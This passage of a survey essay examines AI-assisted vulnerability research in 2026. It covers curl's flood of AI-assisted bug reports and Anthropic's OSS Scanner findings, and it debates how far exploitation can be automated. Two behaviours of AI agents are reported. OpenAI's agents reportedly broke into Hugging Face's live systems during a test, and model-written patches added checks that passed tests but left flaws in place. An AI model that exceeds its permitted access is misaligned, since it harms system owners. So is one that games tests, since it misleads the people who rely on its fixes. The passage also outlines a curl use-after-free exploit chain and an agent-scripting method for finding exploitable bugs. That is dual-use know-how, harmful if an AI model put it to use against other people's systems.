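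Anthropic's tools still found a vulnerability in curl after Mythos had returned an empty list. On 15 September, three weeks after Stenberg's post, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported CVE-2026-92392, which Tong had found with the company's new OSS Scanner. The curl team rated its severity high, a rating it had used only twice since 2021. In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), Stenberg called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time.

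The flaw is a use-after-free in uploads over HTTP/2, which carries several transfers over one connection. A malicious server pauses the upload, sends part of a response and cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open. curl ends the transfer but keeps a pointer to the transfer's record in memory. The program using curl then frees the record and starts shutting curl down. During the shutdown, curl follows the old pointer and sends the server a request that leaks memory addresses, which the attacker needs because modern systems randomise them. curl stores the server's reply in the memory that used to hold the record. The reply replaces the address of a function that curl is about to call, so curl runs the attacker's code instead.

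Tong supplied a working demonstration, but Stenberg thinks a real attack would rarely succeed. The victim has to upload about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, and memory has to be arranged in the right way, which varies between Linux distributions and library versions. A failed attack would usually just crash curl. The maintainers therefore rated the bug below "critical", but they brought the next release forward by two weeks.

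Stenberg could only presume that Anthropic's models were involved, so the find doesn't show how good any one model is. But it weakens his reassurance in late May that almost nobody was finding terrible vulnerabilities in curl.

### Forty-five claimed vulnerabilities

By October, Stenberg considered the slop problem over. In *"ignore the slop"* (2026), he wrote that slop reports had practically disappeared since spring and that AI had played a part in all of the hundreds of reports from the last few months. He inferred the AI use from the reports' length and style, since few reporters name their tools. The reports were usually accurate and often included a good proof of concept, but they were far too long. He found AI poor at telling bugs from vulnerabilities and at judging severity, though he noted that human reporters have the same weakness.

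One of curl's maintainers had enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, which Anthropic now runs as a service for open-source projects. On 5 November, the scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low. Stenberg published the team's initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
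| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong finding described the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, but only one in nine was right about security.

Both can be true because a proof of concept shows that something goes wrong, but whether an attacker could exploit it depends on how people use the software. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes two common cases. In one, a model finds a combination of curl's options that causes a problem but that no real program is likely to use. In the other, the failure happens every time, so any programmer who wrote such code would notice it before release.

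Experienced maintainers also find it difficult to tell vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. In his weekly email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg described confirming a vulnerability one Friday afternoon and then deciding that it was just a bug. The team has also become stricter about what it rates a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% in November is not directly comparable with the 15–16% in April. Under the old standard, some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities.

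### Too many real reports

Good reports take more work than slop because the team has to fix the bugs they describe. By late May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg usually worked about 50 hours a week on curl, but he was now working more than ever and spending almost all his days on the reports. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

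The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He thought it unlikely that attackers had benefited, but said it was too early to know.

The pressure resumed, and since 26 October the team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity problems in public. Stenberg says each report still needs as much work, but he hopes more people will share it. Public reports may also lead to better fixes. Whenever curl announces new CVEs, researchers now use models to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the patches, and he would like them to do this before the release. The drawback is that attackers get a little longer to use a flaw before users have the fix. Stenberg accepts this for minor flaws and thinks it unlikely that anyone will post a severe one by mistake, because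 researchers almost never understate their findings.

The team has also discussed dismissing low-severity reports altogether, but the CVE system has an appeals process, so if curl refuses to assign a number to a real vulnerability, someone else can. By 18 November, eleven of the bugs from OSS Scanner were still waiting for a fix. Most of the programme's findings were bugs no user had ever run into, and Stenberg was considering leaving the programme if they remained so trivial.

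### How typical curl is

Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in April that they were seeing the same rise in good AI-assisted reports. He called his poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed a change were probably more likely to answer, but the replies do show that the change was not limited to curl.

Software can check findings more easily in Firefox than in curl. The automatic checks that weeded out false positives in Firefox work best on memory errors, and Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language would have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026. Such checks would probably have missed most of the other 67, so people would have had to judge them.

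AI tools may also look less dangerous on curl than they would on other software, because few projects have been audited as heavily. In August, AISLE announced six vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Curl has published three at those levels since 2021. The FFmpeg ratings come from AISLE's own announcement, but they fit Stenberg's warning that any project that has not yet used AI tools will probably find a huge number of flaws.

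In thirteen days, curl's team, which has a full-time lead developer, dealt with 30 of the 41 real defects OSS Scanner had found. Many projects would struggle to fix so many. In April, Stenberg warned that some would have trouble with the growing backlog unless they found more maintainers. Meanwhile, attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools, and users take even longer to install a fix than projects take to release it.

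## Arguments about how much of the work can be automated

Dullien has written little about automating vulnerability research with LLMs, and more about LLMs in general. The abstract of *Revisiting 2017* (2024), his sequel to a 2017 keynote on AI in attack and defence, gives the topic but not his conclusions. His fullest argument for limits on what AI can do is a July 2024 blog post, *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)*. It disputes the fear that a superhuman AI will suddenly appear and kill everyone, and doesn't discuss bug-finding.

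### Dullien on text and experiment

Dullien starts with the limits of what a model can learn by reading. Probability exercises often use biased coins, but when he and another mathematician tried to bias real coins with pliers and tape, they found it very hard to get even a reliable 52–48 split. Someone who knew coins only from text would not suspect this. He adds that people rarely write down the practical knowledge a job needs, which is why cooks and woodworkers learn by doing.

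A machine has to experiment to make progress, and experiments in the physical world are slow and expensive. The program AlphaGo avoided this problem because the rules of Go are fixed and known, and a computer can cheaply play out many games and judge the positions. But in a conflict, the rules change and every move gives the opponent an opportunity.

By these criteria, writing an exploit is much closer to Go than to cooking. An agent can run the target program thousands of times on its own machine and use a debugger to see what happened each time. Dullien says that in software, theory is close to practice most of the time. His 2011 objection, that a program's state may rule out the path a solver has chosen, is also weaker for an agent that can test the path by running the program. But his reasoning predicts trouble in a live network, where defenders respond.

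His later statements suggest that he expects more automation. In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), on his blog ADD / XOR / ROL, he expected LLMs to keep solving more of the problems that were then out of reach, though he described an LLM as a function that generates sequences of words and objected to people crediting it with values or a will.

By June 2026, Dullien had also contributed to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, a page of warnings on a site that tracks how soon attackers exploit published flaws. In his warning, he calls every patch "an exploit blueprint" and predicts that AI will greatly shorten the time from patch to exploit. Claude Mythos Preview built eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches, which supports his prediction. The prediction is compatible with his 2024 argument, because a patch shows where the flaw is and an agent can test its exploit in private.

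### Heelan's two conditions

In January 2026, Heelan asked which tasks an organisation could scale up by buying tokens instead of hiring people. For a task to qualify, he said, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, and it must have a verifier that quickly and accurately checks whether it has found one. The search requires a suitable environment, suitable tools and a model that responds sensibly to results, so that extra tokens lead to new possibilities instead of the same failures.

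Exploit writing meets both conditions, at least on a target as small as QuickJS, but finding flaws meets them only in part. Heelan cites OpenAI's Aardvark project, which reported more and better bugs as it used more tokens, but an agent cannot tell from a crash whether curl's maintainers will call the bug a vulnerability. The search can also stall even when results are easy to check, as when GPT-5.4 kept solving the same few Windows tasks.

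Heelan then separated work that an agent can do offline from work that it must do in a live network. An exploit developer can fail ten thousand times in private and use only the attempt that worked. An intruder trying to move between a company's machines, stay hidden and copy data out has to do some of the trial and error inside the real network. If defenders notice one wrong action, they may remove the intruder and end the operation.

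Small risks add up quickly under those conditions. If an intrusion takes 50 actions and each has an independent 98% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all 50 go unnoticed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In offline work, a 2% failure rate per step would only slightly increase the cost.

Heelan said his experiments revealed less about live work, so he proposed the automation of site reliability engineering as an indirect indicator, or "canary". Site reliability engineers keep companies' production systems running and, like intruders, can do irreversible damage with one action, such as deleting the live database. In January, Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated this job. If companies began successfully selling agents that did it using general-purpose models, he thought the same models could probably automate many of an intruder's tasks.

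There has been no clear public sign since then that any company has handed over all of this work. However, attackers may not have to wait for that. A company cannot accept a 64% chance of wrecking its own systems, but a criminal gang attacking twenty companies at those odds would still get through about seven intrusions unnoticed. The canary is a better guide to espionage against a single chosen target, where being caught once can ruin the operation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, according to METR (August 2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

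### Ptacek on the price of attention

Thomas Ptacek spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws for a living. He argued in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (March 2026) that agents will soon replace most human vulnerability research.

He thinks most software has been safe partly because few skilled people looked at it. Exploit developers once learned the dull details of how font libraries arrange their memory because that got them into browsers, which were valuable targets. They had little reason to bother with printers or routers. Agents provide skilled attention at almost no cost, so attackers can aim at everything, including devices that someone has to visit and patch by hand. Heelan made a similar prediction in January. He was almost certain that agents could produce working exploits for a huge number of routers and cameras in less than a week, though he did not report a test.

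Ptacek's main evidence is a method that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described to him. A short script starts an agent on each of a project's source files. It tells each agent that it is in a hacking competition and must find an exploitable vulnerability. The runs take different routes through the code because each starts from a different file. The script then gives each report to a fresh run, which checks whether the flaw is exploitable. Ptacek puts the success rate at almost 100%.

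The argument assumes that most vulnerability research is the patient application of known ideas. Ptacek estimates that researchers have spent 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on huge jigsaw puzzles, which agents can now solve. Lam (2026) describes a case from the following month that fits this well. Lam started work at the security firm Calif on 6 April and installed Claude Code at 10:18. By 11:24 Lam had found a vulnerability in radare2, a reverse-engineering program, and by 11:48 had a proof of concept that ran code remotely. The fix was in place by 17:00.

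But Lam chose the target with some care. Lam already used radare2, had built a hacking challenge around it in 2024, and knew that programs reading many file formats tend to have bugs. An attacker without that knowledge could search more programs instead, if each search is cheap enough. Kroah-Hartman's *LLMs and the kernel security process* cites an unnamed person who spent $10,000 on tokens to analyse 200 targets in three days and verified 108 critical findings. That is about $93 per finding, but outsiders cannot check an anonymous case.

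The search does not require the best models either. In APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026), Niels Provos, who has run security at Google and Stripe, reports using GLM 5.1 to look for flaws in a widely used library without steering the model. Anyone can rent a machine to run it, and an audit costs from tens of dollars to the low hundreds. When an agent stalls, the system still hands the problem to a person instead of letting the model classify the code as fine.

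### Objections from Ptacek's colleagues

Ptacek tried his forecast on several veteran researchers. All of them agreed with its direction, but some thought he had overstated it.

One person at a large software company expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even after flaws become easy to find, and thought the best results would go to people who combine agents with formal methods and program analysis. RAPTOR, which Evron wrote with Dullien and others, takes a similar approach. It connects Claude Code to two static analysers and a fuzzer, though they call it a quick hack. Carlini's script used none of these tools. Mozilla's audits depended on letting agents run test cases, but that is much simpler than using formal methods.

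Another researcher, whom Ptacek calls the smartest he knows, agreed that agents will produce working zero-days in everything, but only as variations on documented techniques. Many techniques have never been written down, and the researcher doubted whether agents could work them out. Dullien had made the same point about cooks. An agent can experiment on software in a way that a reader of cookbooks cannot, which counts somewhat against this doubt. GPT-5.2 may have worked out such a technique when it solved Heelan's hardest QuickJS task with an apparently undocumented method, though Heelan suspected that specialists already knew it. But GPT-6 Astra still solved nothing at Irregular's highest level of difficulty.

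Ptacek accepts that this leaves room for people at the very top of the field, but replies that most exploit development is not new science and that his own most damaging findings tended to be boring. His case is therefore strong for the ordinary work of finding and exploiting known kinds of flaw. The near-perfect success rate is harder to generalise, because Carlini's method relies on a model to judge whether a flaw is exploitable. By contrast, curl's maintainers agreed with only one in nine of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner claimed in November.

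### Whether agents favour attackers

In April 2026, Mathias Payer argued in *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* that agents currently give attackers an advantage. He reasoned that many mitigations protect a program by making an exploit tedious to write, and that an agent that sees the result of each attempt can keep improving the exploit until it works. Payer concluded that such mitigations had become useless, that exploits would become a cheap commodity and that developers would face a flood of valid bug reports.

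"Useless" was too strong a word for the models of that spring, because some of their exploits still worked after Wang and colleagues switched on the main protections, though most failed. Payer's forecast of a flood has been more accurate. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, usually has its yearly release in September, but Willison (2026) reports that version 19 came two months late, mainly because its developers had to deal with flaws reported with AI help.

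Payer hoped that agents would also learn to patch the bugs they found. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by having Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 patch six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Because the study covered only six flaws, all of them complex, it is weak evidence of how often agents would fail on routine ones. Hoodlet discussed the results with Bressers (2026) in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

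Heelan's second condition helps explain these failures. A verifier can accept an exploit that works once. Fully verifying a patch would require ruling out every other way of reaching the flaw and confirming that the program still works correctly. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, so an agent can pass them without fixing the problem.

Josh Aas is more hopeful about defenders who have money and staff. In *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), published by ISRG, the non-profit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt, Aas reasons that because a program contains a finite number of vulnerabilities, each fix leaves attackers fewer to find. Aas guessed in July that projects with the means and motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of the year, but expected most other projects to become extremely vulnerable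 because attackers would quickly notice which ones had fallen behind.

The number of flaws falls only if developers fix old ones faster than they add new ones, and ISRG acknowledges that a fix can itself introduce a vulnerability. Curl's developers are motivated and have used these tools for more than a year, yet its October release contained more CVEs than any other in 2026. This is consistent with Aas's argument, since a thorough search produces a peak before a decline, but curl had not visibly passed its peak by then. Payer also expects code to improve as projects adopt these tools. He and Aas differ mainly over the period before then, when attackers can benefit from every program that nobody has yet cleaned up.

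### Who has to judge the findings

Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the AI security company RunSybil, argued at Black Hat Asia in 2026 that human expertise is still essential for validating findings and assessing their real-world impact, according to a summary on daily.dev. He compared the arrival of LLMs to that of fuzzers in the 2000s.

This claim is weaker for validation than for assessing impact, because software can already confirm many memory errors. Impact is harder to assess automatically, since it depends on facts that are often missing from the code, such as who uses a program and what its users trust. Curl's experience with overrated bugs supports the point about impact. In October, Stenberg (2026) said in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem, so most of the work is judging the reports.

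Some of those missing facts could be written down. The Linux kernel's security team has begun documenting its threat model, which sets out the attacks the kernel should withstand, and an LLM could read that document. But Kroah-Hartman still considers the best models wrong about a quarter of the time, and curl's list of problems that don't count as vulnerabilities has not stopped AI-assisted reporters from claiming too many vulnerabilities. Better documentation would probably reduce the need for human judgement without removing it.

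Even if people remain necessary, they may not be outside researchers. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who maintains open-source software, argues that LLMs now find problems about as well as most security researchers. According to tl;dr sec's summary, the difficult part is deciding which problems are real and which affect users. An unknown outsider's report helps little with that, because a maintainer can get roughly the same information by running an LLM. If Valsorda is right, maintainers would do the judging, so Herbert-Voss could be right about human judgement and Ptacek could also be right about the trade.

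### More recorded flaws, the same share exploited

Ptacek and Payer expect cheaper exploits to help attackers, but a flaw does damage only if someone exploits it. By mid-November 2026, public records listed more than 100,000 vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Using VulnCheck's figures, Clubic (November 2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the share attackers exploit still stayed near 1.4%.

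When the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stays steady but the total grows, the number exploited still rises. A share of 1.4% means about 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. Attackers may also start using some of the 2026 flaws later, and the figures leave out undetected attacks. They also don't measure damage, since attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

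The steady share counts against the fear that attackers will soon exploit most of what AI finds. Caleb Sima, who also signed the Zero Day Clock page, warned that no defence could survive if AI raised the share of flaws with working exploits from under 5% to 60%. Even then, attackers would not necessarily use them all, because a gang that already has a reliable way into a company gains little from a second one.

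Attackers have become much faster at exploiting the flaws they do use. According to Kroah-Hartman, the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days in 2026, so attacks now tend to begin before the flaw is public. A company cannot prevent those attacks by installing patches more quickly. In Resilient Cyber's *You Don't Need a Frontier Model to Find Zero Days*, Provos says companies already have more known vulnerabilities than they can handle, so he thinks they need systems that stay safe when one part fails more than they need faster ways to find or patch flaws.
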